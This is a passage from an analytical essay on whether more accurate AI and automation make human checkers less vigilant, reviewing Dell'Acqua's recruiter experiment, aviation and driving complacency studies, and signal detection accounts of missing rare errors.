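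This also casts doubt on another of Dell'Acqua's analyses, which estimates how following the AI more often affects performance. Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often than recruiters with the 75% AI followed theirs. The analysis essentially divides the difference in accuracy between the groups by the difference in how often they followed the AI. The result is negative, but it isn't significant for right decisions and is only weakly significant for the confidence-weighted score. Dell'Acqua concludes that following the good AI more often lowered performance. That follows only if nothing else that affects accuracy differed between the groups, but they had different AIs and spent different amounts of time. Following the 85% AI every time would have raised accuracy by more than ten points.

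### Experienced recruiters

Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI mostly to experienced recruiters, who he thinks are more likely to judge for themselves. He split the sample by whether people agreed that they had considerable recruiting experience.

| Right decisions | Less experienced (49 people) | More experienced (113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.9% | 73.2% |
| 75% AI | 70.3% | 76.3% |
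| 85% AI | 72.4% | 74.2% |
| Perfect AI | 86.7% | 84.1% |

The less experienced recruiters did better with the 85% AI than with the 75% AI, while the more experienced ones did better with the 75% AI. The more experienced recruiters also did worse with the perfect AI, because they overruled it more often. The results look similar when split by experience with AI in recruiting. The 47 people with such experience were right 77.5% of the time with the 75% AI, 73.5% with the 85% AI and only 80.8% with the perfect one.

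But these groups are very small, with only about 12 of the 49 less experienced recruiters in each arm. The 75% AI raised accuracy by 3.1 points among experienced recruiters and by 0.4 among the others, a difference smaller than its margin of error. Recruiters also rated how experienced they were after finishing the task, so how well their work with the AI had gone could have affected their answers. With the 85% AI, experienced recruiters gained less over having no AI than inexperienced ones did, but they were still right slightly more often. Dell'Acqua writes that they performed worse, which is true only of the gain.

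### Collins's objections

In his blog post *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the behavioural-science writer Jason Collins raises several objections, starting with how the AI would perform without the recruiters. The 85% AI alone would beat the recruiters in every group except the one with the perfect AI, which it would roughly match. Recruiters with the 75% AI added almost nothing to its accuracy, and those with the 85% AI lowered accuracy from 85% to 74%. Collins concludes that recruiters with AI help are, if anything, too vigilant, and that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

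Dell'Acqua gives reasons to keep a person involved. Applicants can tailor a CV to get past an algorithm, and a recruiter may know things about the job that the AI doesn't. Some employers will also want a person to make the final decision whatever the accuracy figures are, and they still need to choose an AI. These are reasonable points, but the experiment could not test the first two. The candidates were survey respondents with no reason to game an algorithm, and the job advertisement warned recruiters that there was little information about each candidate. Collins seems to be right about this task, but the experiment has little bearing on jobs where the person knows something important that the AI doesn't.

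Collins also points out that the descriptions the recruiters read of their AIs differed in more than accuracy. Recruiters with the 85% AI read that it had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates. Those with the 75% AI read that it had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes", and that the company was "pleased". Collins doubts that people react much to the difference between 75% and 85%, and suspects that any effect may come from the wording. If so, a firm could keep the better AI and describe it more modestly.

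The wording could also matter because many of the freelancers, according to Dell'Acqua, said that their main goal was to satisfy the client. A client who is "very pleased" with the AI's choices is hinting at what it wants to hear. But the recruiters had more than the description to go on, since they saw eight of the AI's recommendations and learned whether their own decisions were right. Better products also tend to come with warmer descriptions, so the experiment may give a fair picture of what happens when a firm introduces a better AI and praises it. It still can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of praise. The two AIs were also different programs, which may have made different kinds of mistakes.

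The last objection, from Collins, is that "a weak treatment and a p-value scraping under 0.05" are classic signs of a result that won't replicate. In Dell'Acqua's defence, he registered his hypotheses and main analyses before contacting any recruiters, and the 75% AI group is more accurate in all four versions of the comparison. But those versions reuse the same decisions by 81 people, so their agreement adds little evidence. Dell'Acqua also registered two measures of accuracy, and only one shows a difference. The registration was still under embargo when Collins wrote, so he couldn't check whether it gave one measure priority.

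Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but is more optimistic about time and effort. I agree about time, because the gap between the two groups is more than 11 seconds and very unlikely to be chance. I don't see similar support for a difference in effort in the click data.

### Retellings and replications

The best-known account of the experiment gets an important result wrong. In *Why great AI produces lazy humans*, an extract from his book *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick (2024) writes that recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. But recruiters with the 85% AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI (74.4% compared with 72.3%), though the difference isn't statistically significant. Mollick also writes that the recruiters with the better AI became less skilled in their own judgement and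 missed brilliant applicants. Dell'Acqua didn't test their unaided judgement afterwards or report how many of their mistakes were rejections of good candidates.

Mollick may have had another experiment in mind, which he describes just before this one. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which he and Dell'Acqua both worked on, management consultants were given a business problem that the researchers had chosen because the AI would get it wrong. Consultants without AI were right 84% of the time, and those with AI were right 60% or 71% of the time, depending on whether they received a short introduction to using it. But this compares having AI with having none, on a task where the AI fails, so it can't show that people do worse with a better AI than with a weaker one.

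Other retellings leave out results that complicate the story. The Human Shift's *Are You Falling Asleep at the Wheel?* describes three groups and reports that the recruiters with the best AI did worse. It omits a fourth group, which had the perfect AI and did best by more than nine points. The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" without mentioning that the two middle groups were almost equally accurate. It does note that Dell'Acqua isn't recommending older, worse models. He suggests "custom AI" designed to keep people engaged.

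The paper doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a later article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote, still lists it as a 2022 working paper. There doesn't seem to be a direct replication either. Collins suggests one that mixes the descriptions and the accuracy figures, to find out which of them people respond to.

Agarwal and colleagues tested a closely related idea in their fact-checking experiment, and they contrast their result with Dell'Acqua's. They found that the AI's information helped more than people's reduced effort hurt. A larger experiment, *Bias in the loop* (2025), varied the quality of AI suggestions in a data-labelling task with 2,784 people. It separately measured undercorrection (missing the AI's errors) and overcorrection (changing its correct answers to wrong ones).

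## How attention moves away from reliable automation in cockpits, control rooms and cars

Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw one application at a time and had plenty of time to read it. Pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers usually have several things to watch, and looking at one means looking away from another. On 29 December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami were so busy with a cockpit light that they didn't notice the autopilot had disengaged. The plane slowly lost height and crashed.

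Gawron (2019) uses this crash to illustrate a wider pattern in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the American research organisation MITRE. Researchers had analysed 143 incidents from American aviation's confidential reporting system to find out why people had failed to monitor. The most common reason was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. The two overlap, since a crew that relies on the autopilot is also freer to turn to other tasks. The analysts also had only the crews' reports to go on.

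### How the shift happens

A pilot who steers by hand, keeps the fuel tanks balanced and watches engine gauges that a computer also monitors has to divide attention among the three tasks. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) summarises theories of monitoring, which assume that people look at a source of information more often when they expect to learn something valuable from it and less often when looking takes effort.

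At first the pilot checks the gauges regularly, but finds nothing that the computer hasn't already dealt with. The steering, meanwhile, drifts constantly, so every look at it is useful. The pilot therefore checks the gauges less and less. If the computer misses a fault between two checks and nothing bad follows, the pilot never learns of it, and so has no reason to resume checking regularly.

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review explains complacency and automation bias with a single model. A machine's good record, together with the person's attitudes and workload, leads the person to give less attention to the information behind the machine's output. They may look less often, or look without taking in what they see. As long as nothing goes wrong, their experience suggests that this is safe, which Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". Noticing a failure interrupts the process.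 The model explains why the same person might miss a fault the machine didn't flag and also follow a wrong instruction, because in both cases they haven't properly checked the machine's output against other information.

This resembles the economic comparison between the benefit and the cost of a check, except that nobody has to decide deliberately. A large part of the cost *C* is whatever the person neglects while checking. If there is nothing else to do, that part disappears, and people should keep checking even a reliable machine.

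### The flight simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they regarded as the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while the computer monitored the engine gauges.

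*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in more detail, for 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected this, a red light came on and the fault was gone within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't, the fault disappeared and no signal showed that they had missed it.

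The researchers varied how many faults the computer caught:

| Automation | Faults the computer caught, per ten minutes | Faults left for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Alternating every ten minutes | 14, then 9, or the reverse | 2, then 7, or the reverse |

People using a computer whose reliability alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those using one with constant reliability caught only about a third. The difference was not statistically significant in the first ten minutes, but it grew over the sessions. The 1993 article describes it as substantial after about 20 minutes.

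In the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the computer's fault detection without warning, which left participants with a fault to catch about every 37 seconds on average. Those who had worked with constant reliability improved, but they still caught fewer faults than those who had worked with alternating reliability. The rarity of the faults can't fully explain this, although people miss a larger share of rare targets even when looking for them.

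When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to monitor, the participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This fits the idea that complacency depends on competing work. It also makes the complacency finding harder to apply to someone who only reviews AI output, unless email and a queue of other cases compete for that person's attention.

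### Was it the level of reliability or its constancy?

Parasuraman and colleagues found that how well people detected faults depended on whether the computer's reliability stayed constant. Detection did not differ significantly between people whose computer always caught 87.5% of faults and people whose computer always caught 56.25%. The experiment therefore did not find that more accurate machines make people less vigilant, although some writers cite it as proof that they do.

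The researchers had expected constant reliability to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter reinforces that view. People whose computer consistently caught nine of every sixteen faults could apparently settle into the view that it was good enough, while people whose computer varied in reliability could not.

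But the experiment was a weak test of whether the level of reliability matters. If the researchers divided the 24 people equally, each constant level had only six. Neither level was close to the reliability of a real autopilot, so the result can't rule out a decline between, say, 90% and 99.9%. In an experiment with 120 non-pilots, Singh, Tiwari and Singh compared three kinds of reliability and found more complacency when reliability was constantly high.

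Similar catch rates at the two constant levels also mean very different numbers of missed faults. If both groups caught a third, people with the better computer missed 1.3 faults every ten minutes and people with the worse one missed 4.7. When reliability alternated, people missed about 0.8 on average, although the computer caught only 72% of faults on average. Making the automation consistently less reliable would therefore have gained nothing here, but making it unpredictable seems to have helped a lot. Few firms would want to buy an unpredictable machine, but the same reasoning has led researchers to test passing a task back and forth between person and machine.

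The instructions may have enlarged the effect. The researchers told everyone to focus on steering and fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, but also to catch what the computer missed because it was not completely reliable. Someone who largely ignored the gauges was still following the first instruction. The instructions can't explain why people with constant reliability did so much worse, however, because everyone received the same ones.

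### Does a missed failure prove too little checking?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a fault doesn't prove an operator was complacent. A person monitoring several instruments can't look at all of them at once. The best they can do is check each one as often as its behaviour and importance warrant, and they may still miss a fault while rightly looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher therefore needs a benchmark for how often people should have looked at each instrument.

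In the simulator, each missed fault was visible for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognised every fault in view would catch a third of them, while someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%. The whole difference in detection between constant and alternating reliability could therefore come from glancing every 30 seconds instead of every 12, even if people never lost concentration while looking. Whether glancing every 30 seconds is often enough depends on the consequences of a missed fault. In the simulator there were none, because the fault corrected itself.

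Two findings still suggest that people with constant reliability looked too little. First, they did no better at steering or managing fuel than people with alternating reliability, who therefore seem to have caught many more faults without neglecting their other tasks. Second, people whose computer stayed at 56.25% reliability had more reason to look, with seven faults to catch every ten minutes compared with an average of four and a half under alternating reliability, yet they caught a smaller share. Extra looking may have been tiring in a way that the steering and fuel scores didn't measure, but it would be odd if only the people with fewer faults to find thought it worth the effort.

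Eye-tracking studies provide more direct evidence. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, cite several in which operators looked at the raw information less often when a machine handled a task than when they did it by hand. These studies show reduced checking without inferring it from missed failures, but they don't show that operators checked too little. Showing that requires a benchmark like the one in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In that study, monitoring improved with time, which is the opposite of what learned carelessness predicts.

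### Where the attention goes

If people neglect the gauges to steer, their steering should improve. Another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues provides some evidence of this. In it, 24 people did the same three tasks, and the computer took over one of them for ten minutes at a time. Automating one task improved steering and gauge monitoring for those who still did them by hand, but the benefit shrank with practice. People noticed 50% of the small irregularities the researchers had built into the automated task when that task was steering, 40% when it was the gauges and 25% when it was fuel.

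But in the experiment on reliability, the people who neglected the gauges did not steer better. Gawron describes an experiment in which 40 students monitored an automated system for failures while steering and managing fuel by hand. Those who scored high on a questionnaire about "complacency potential" were worse at both monitoring and steering. If their attention had simply moved from the automated task to the manual one, they should have steered better than the others. They also tended to be more easily bored and to report more everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts.

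Gouraud and colleagues suggest that some of the attention leaves the work altogether. They describe an experiment in which pilots flew simulated approaches and reported at intervals what they were thinking about. With higher levels of automation and nothing to do, pilots thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the rest of the flight. Across other studies in their review, people's minds wandered 24% to 60% of the time, and more often during easy, familiar and monotonous tasks. Gouraud and colleagues leave cause and effect open, since complacency could free attention that then wanders, or a wandering mind could make a person more willing to leave the machine alone.

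An airline benefits when a pilot stops watching a reliable system in order to plan a descent, but it gains little if the pilot's mind wanders instead. Similarly, although Dell'Acqua's model treats workers' reduced effort as a saving when the AI improves, how much their employer benefits depends on whether they put that effort into other useful work.

Removing competing tasks also has limited benefits. People who only had to monitor did well in the laboratory, but sessions lasted half an hour and there was a fault to find every few minutes. Over a long night with almost nothing to detect, operators face the older problem Bainbridge described, that it is hard to keep watching when little happens, and their own thoughts distract them as another task would.

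### Systems that almost never fail

The more reliable computer in the 1993 experiments missed one fault in eight, which would be unacceptable in an aircraft. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. No laboratory can reproduce a failure rate that low, but researchers can let the automation work perfectly until it fails once.

*Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), by Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman, tested whether people notice an automated system's only failure. In demanding monitoring tasks, people were less likely to notice the failure when it came late in a half-hour session than when it came early. This vigilance decrement appeared even when people had no other task, provided the monitoring was complex enough. The 1993 article's finding that people monitor well if they have nothing else to do therefore doesn't hold for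 every kind of monitoring.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested whether higher reliability makes monitoring worse. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. One study included a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability rose and as people gained experience with the system. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring. Performance also depended heavily on how hard the displays were to read, and people did worst when monitoring took more thought.

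This is better evidence than the 1993 experiments that people catch a smaller share of failures as a machine improves. But the total number of missed failures did not necessarily rise. If reliability rises from 90% to 99%, someone who used to catch 95% of failures would miss as many as before only if their catch rate fell to 50%. Someone who used to catch less than 90% would miss fewer than before even if they now caught none.

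The two studies also found that trust rose and monitoring fell as the system became more reliable. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on what appears to be the same research, adds that people who trusted automation more, felt more confident with it and used it more often were worse monitors overall. Trust may have caused the poor monitoring, but poor monitoring may also have increased trust, because people who monitor poorly see fewer of the system's failures and so have less reason to distrust it. The two effects would reinforce each other.

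People's vigilance may depend more on what they are told about a machine's reliability than on their own experience of it. *Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (2023), by Vanessa Bowden and colleagues, used a simulation of air traffic control to separate the two effects. The reliability people had been led to expect affected how well they detected the one failure, but the reliability they had experienced did not. This supports Collins's suspicion that the description of an AI could influence people independently of its accuracy. The result fits less well with the idea that people learn carelessness from a long run of successes, although an afternoon in a laboratory may be too short for much of that learning.

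Experiments in which the automation fails only once are realistic but produce very little information, because each participant either notices the failure or doesn't. If half of one group would notice it and 70% of another would, researchers need more than 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller experiments that find no effect of reliability may have missed a large effect.

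### When high reliability did little harm

Gegoff and colleagues asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A decision aid recommended one based on how fast each would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. The aid gave fully accurate information on either 65% or 90% of missions. For half the participants, the screen also showed how the aid had reached its scores, such as the penalty it applied for a thunderstorm. Participants had up to a minute to decide, and learned after each mission whether the aid had been right.

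People with the more reliable aid trusted it more and made correct decisions faster, in 14.3 seconds on average instead of 17.2. But reliability had no statistically significant overall effect on how often people rejected wrong recommendations (p = 0.11).

One comparison does look like complacency. Among people who could see the aid's reasoning, those with the 65% aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations and those with the 90% aid rejected 65%. Reliability made no difference among people who saw less of the reasoning. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency didn't protect people from following a highly reliable aid when it was wrong, possibly because people didn't look closely at the extra information. That may be right, but the data don't establish that reliability affected the two groups differently (p = 0.12 for the interaction). The rates are also noisy, since the 90% aid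 gave inaccurate information on only 12 missions and still recommended the right vehicle on some of those.

Even if the fall from 76% to 65% is real, people followed fewer wrong recommendations from the better aid. The 65% aid gave inaccurate information on 42 missions. If the same fraction of these led to a wrong recommendation as with the 90% aid, people who could see the reasoning followed about 2.4 times as many wrong recommendations from the 65% aid as from the 90% aid.

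High reliability probably did so little harm here because the task differed from the one in the flight simulator. Participants had no second task, and they had to state on every mission whether the aid's information was accurate. They also got immediate feedback, so they found out when they had missed an error, unlike participants monitoring the engine gauges. People who approve an AI's work one item after another may also have no competing task, but they rarely learn straight away that they were wrong.

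### How slowly trust follows performance

The trust people report in a machine doesn't closely follow its performance. They may therefore check it less as it becomes more reliable without checking correspondingly more when it gets worse.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, showed people images made of orange and blue squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and asked which colour was more common. After answering, people saw an automated system's recommendation and could change their answer. The system's accuracy changed after every 50 of the 300 images, rising from 50% to 100% for some people and falling from 100% to 50% for others.

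Participants rated how far they could trust the system after every ten images. The ratings hardly changed and were similar in both groups throughout. Behaviour changed slightly more. When the system disagreed with their first answer, people whose system was improving became more willing to switch, by about two percentage points per step, and people whose system was getting worse became less willing, by about three. Neither trend is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is. Over the whole experiment, the system's accuracy changed by 50 percentage points, while willingness to switch changed by perhaps 10 to 15.

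Participants in that experiment never learned the right answers. Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated it in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence in Dynamically Reliable Automation* with 80 people who found out after every image whether they and the system had been right. Trust still didn't follow reliability. This time, people who had started with the perfect system trusted it more throughout, even once it was no better than chance, seemingly because their first impressions persisted despite the feedback.

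Holland and Neyedli infer a "complacency effect" from the fact that people's accuracy rose and fell with the system's. That inference is weak, because anyone who follows a fixed share of a system's advice will do better when the advice is better. On a task this hard, it is also sensible to follow a system that is right 90% of the time. The worrying result is that people whose system was deteriorating still rated its advice as highly as before in the last stretch, when it had become worthless.

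Older experiments that Gawron describes support the same conclusion. Students could choose whether to use an automated system for sorting letters from numbers, and the share who used it did not fall after it failed. When pilots did a similar task, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

The risk for someone who checks an AI's work is that the system gets worse after a good start, perhaps because a supplier changes the model or the firm begins sending it harder cases. An accounts clerk who formed her habits on easy invoices may keep them when the invoices become complicated. Trust that changes slowly can also protect people for a while, since someone who began with a poor system may keep checking long after a better one has replaced it.

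### Doing more is different from being right more often

A machine can also take over more of a task without becoming more accurate. Gawron reproduces a scale by David Kaber and Mica Endsley with ten levels, from manual control to full automation. At the "decision support" level, the computer helps generate options and the human chooses one. At the "automated decision making" level, the computer also makes the choice. The computer might be equally accurate at both levels.

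*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, combined the results of 18 experiments on the degree of automation. With a higher degree of automation, people and machines together performed better while the machine worked, and people's workload tended to fall. When the machine failed, performance was worse with a higher degree of automation, and people understood the current situation less well. The harm was most likely when automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them.

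This analysis compares machines that do more with machines that do less, though people often cite it alongside the experiments on reliability, as if both showed that better automation makes failures worse. It doesn't show what will happen if a firm replaces a 90% accurate system with a 99% accurate one that does the same job. It is more relevant to a firm that lets its invoice software make payments instead of only suggesting entries.

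The two changes tend to happen together, because people hand over more of a task to a machine once it has proved accurate. Carmakers first automated speed, then steering as well, while the driver remained responsible for watching the road.

### Drivers who get used to the car

Cars with partial automation control their speed, following distance and lane position, but the driver has to supervise constantly and be ready to take over at any moment. Researchers therefore have a fairly clear benchmark for how much a driver should check, which they lack for the invoice clerk. A driver who reads messages for several seconds at motorway speed is checking too little by almost any standard.

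A good test of whether attention falls as accuracy rises would have people use more and less accurate versions of the same car for months. Most simulator studies are much shorter and measure something else. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulator with a small robot that explained what the car was doing and told them when to take over. Half of them heard only accurate information from the robot, while a third of what the others heard was wrong. People with the accurate robot took over faster.

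The robot told drivers when to act, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that reliable automation makes people slow to react. Taylor and colleagues measured how quickly people obey a warning they have reason to believe, and people should obey faster when the warning is reliable. The dangerous case for a driver is when the car makes a mistake and gives no warning, as in the flight simulator, where the green "OK" light stayed on. The drives also lasted only about seven minutes each, which leaves little time for habits to form.

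The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, reported a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020). Twenty people each drove a car for a month. Ten had a Range Rover Evoque that could control its speed and its distance from the car ahead, and the other ten had a Volvo S90 that could also keep itself centred in its lane. Cameras recorded when drivers took both hands off the wheel or turned to something else, such as a phone.

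At first, drivers of the Volvo behaved much the same with the automation as without it. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the lane-centring system as at the start. Once they were used to it, they were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with it on as when they drove manually.

The cars did not become more accurate during that month, so the change must have come from the drivers' experience or something else that changed over time. Learned carelessness predicts such a change. With only ten people per car, the exact multiples deserve little weight. Drivers also chose when to switch the system on, and may have chosen easy roads where looking away was less risky. That could explain some of the difference between automated and manual driving, but it would explain the change over the month only if drivers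 became more selective about where they used the system.

The institute also studied 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month, and reported the results in 2024. When the car detected too little force on the steering wheel, it displayed a reminder, which became more insistent if the driver did nothing. Drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated. Over the weeks, however, they spent more of the time around each reminder looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel, and they let go of the wheel again sooner after the reminder stopped. They had learned to satisfy the monitoring system while paying less attention than driving required.

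Neither study measured how often drivers caught the car's mistakes, because serious ones were too rare. The evidence on serious mistakes comes from crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, closed a long investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. It had reviewed 956 reported crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by the driver had played a part. In many of the crashes for which it had enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard five seconds or more before impact and had time to react. The regulator concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for what Autopilot let them do.

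In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, whose job was to watch the road and intervene, was looking at her phone. In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly. Some months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

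Crash investigators start from a failure that a person missed and work backwards, which is the kind of inference Moray and Inagaki warned about. Here the benchmark makes it much safer to conclude that the driver checked too little, because looking at a phone for long periods is too little checking whether or not anything happens. The investigations can't show how often drivers caught the car's mistakes, since a driver who brakes in time rarely appears in the files. They also can't show whether people have more crashes overall with partial automation than they would have had without it. Finding out would require comparing similar drivers on similar roads, with a reliable count of the miles they drove with the system on.

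## Why rare errors are missed even by people who are looking

Even someone who reads every output as carefully as before can catch a smaller share of errors once the AI improves. Because errors are rarer, an entry that looks slightly odd is more likely to be harmless. The errors that remain may also be harder to see than the ones the AI no longer makes.

### How rarity changes the best decision

Psychologists analyse such judgements with signal detection theory, which separates a person's *sensitivity* (how well she can tell errors from correct outputs) from her *decision criterion* (how suspicious an output must look before she acts).

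Suppose we could score how wrong each invoice entry looks to the clerk. Correct entries average 0 and wrong ones average *d'* (pronounced "d prime"). Scores for both kinds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A larger *d'* means the curves overlap less, so the clerk is more sensitive. She changes an entry if it scores above her criterion, *t*. Raising *t* reduces false corrections but lets more errors through.

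To make as many right decisions as possible, she should change an entry only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. By Bayes' rule, that means setting the criterion at

*t* = *d'*/2 + ln[*a*/(1 − *a*)] / *d'*

where *a* is AI accuracy and ln is the natural logarithm. If half the entries are wrong, the second term is zero and the best criterion lies midway between the two averages. As the AI gets more accurate, the best criterion rises. With *d'* = 2, it works out as follows:

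| AI errors per 1,000 entries | Best criterion *t* | Catch rate | False correction rate | Wrong entries per 1,000 after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 159 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46% | 1.8% | 70 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% | 18 |

The clerk looks equally hard in every row, and her sensitivity never changes. A typical error scores 2, and that score is about seven times as common among wrong entries as among correct ones. If half the entries are wrong, an entry with that score has an 88% chance of being wrong. If one in ten is wrong, the chance is 45%, and if one in fifty is wrong, it is 13%. In the last two cases, she makes fewer mistakes by accepting such entries.

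In this model, total errors still fall as the AI improves beyond 50% accuracy, provided the clerk's sensitivity stays the same and she sets the best criterion. But when only one entry in fifty is wrong, her checking adds very little, reducing the number of wrong entries from 20 to 18. If she kept her old criterion of 1.0, she would catch 84% of the 20 errors but introduce errors into about 155 correct entries.

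### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

That calculation treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, which is reasonable if the clerk overwrites an entry on a hunch. If she opens the scan to check instead, a false alarm takes half a minute of her time, while a miss may cost the firm 360.

If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion falls by ln(*r*)/*d'*. When one entry in fifty is wrong, treating a miss as ten times as bad lowers the best criterion from 2.9 to 1.8 and raises the catch rate from 17% to 58%. In a thousand entries, the clerk then flags about 12 wrong ones and 36 correct ones. To get back to a catch rate of 84%, she would have to treat a miss as 49 times as bad and accept about 155 false alarms. A high catch rate on rare errors therefore usually requires people to accept that most of the entries they flag will be correct.

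People adjust to the stakes, though perhaps not enough. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. When reward and rarity had opposite effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

### Searching for things that are rarely there

The *prevalence effect* is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In a thousand displays, that is 35 missed targets at the higher prevalence and three at the lower.

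Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments that found this effect in radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* gives miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much rarity contributed, because the same screeners might miss many well-hidden weapons even if half the bags contained one.

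*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often radiologists missed the same breast cancers when cancer was rare and when it was common. The study added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where half the cases had cancer. According to a trade-site summary, *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the review.

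Since the cancers were the same, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap. Other differences might explain some of it. For example, healthy women presumably weren't called back for more tests after a false alarm in the review session, so the radiologists could be more suspicious.

Radiologists in the clinic were also far more ready to suspect cancer than someone who only wanted to be right as often as possible. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that screening in North America finds three or four cancers per thousand women. At that rate, someone with a *d'* of 2 who counted misses and false alarms equally would catch only about 3% of cancers. Radiologists who catch 70% evidently, and rightly, treat a missed cancer as much worse than a needless recall.

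Each type of error is rarer than errors overall, which may make the problem worse. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted an item in 92% of cases if it appeared more than 1% of the time, but in only 27% if it appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But an AI with an error rate of 2% could easily make some types of mistake only once in several thousand outputs, so a reviewer may never have seen an example.

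### How far laboratory results apply to AI review

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40% to 60% of displays had a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift. Sensitivity changed by only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, so the true average is probably lower. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

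The shift was considerably larger in experiments that told people after every display whether they had been right. Such feedback keeps confirming that nothing was there. Without it, people who hardly ever find a target may start to suspect they are missing some. In some classification tasks, they even count more and more borderline cases as targets, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the problem in jobs that provide little feedback.

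People who review AI output usually get no prompt feedback, since an office may take months to discover a wrong entry, if it ever does. But they can learn that errors are rare in other ways, such as from a supplier's advertised accuracy of 99%. Bowden and colleagues' air traffic control simulation suggests that people's expectations of a machine matter a good deal. The effect of rarity can also occur without feedback, as it did in an experiment on mind wandering.

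### Whether people really look as hard

Signal detection theory shows that catch rates can fall without any loss of effort, but the experiments don't establish that effort stays constant. According to one influential account that Caruso and colleagues describe, when targets are rare, people require more evidence before they call something a target, and they may also give up sooner when they haven't found one. Giving up sooner is a loss of effort, but it is easy to mistake for a stricter standard of evidence because both reduce hits and false alarms. Someone who stops early comes across fewer targets and fewer harmless objects that resemble them.

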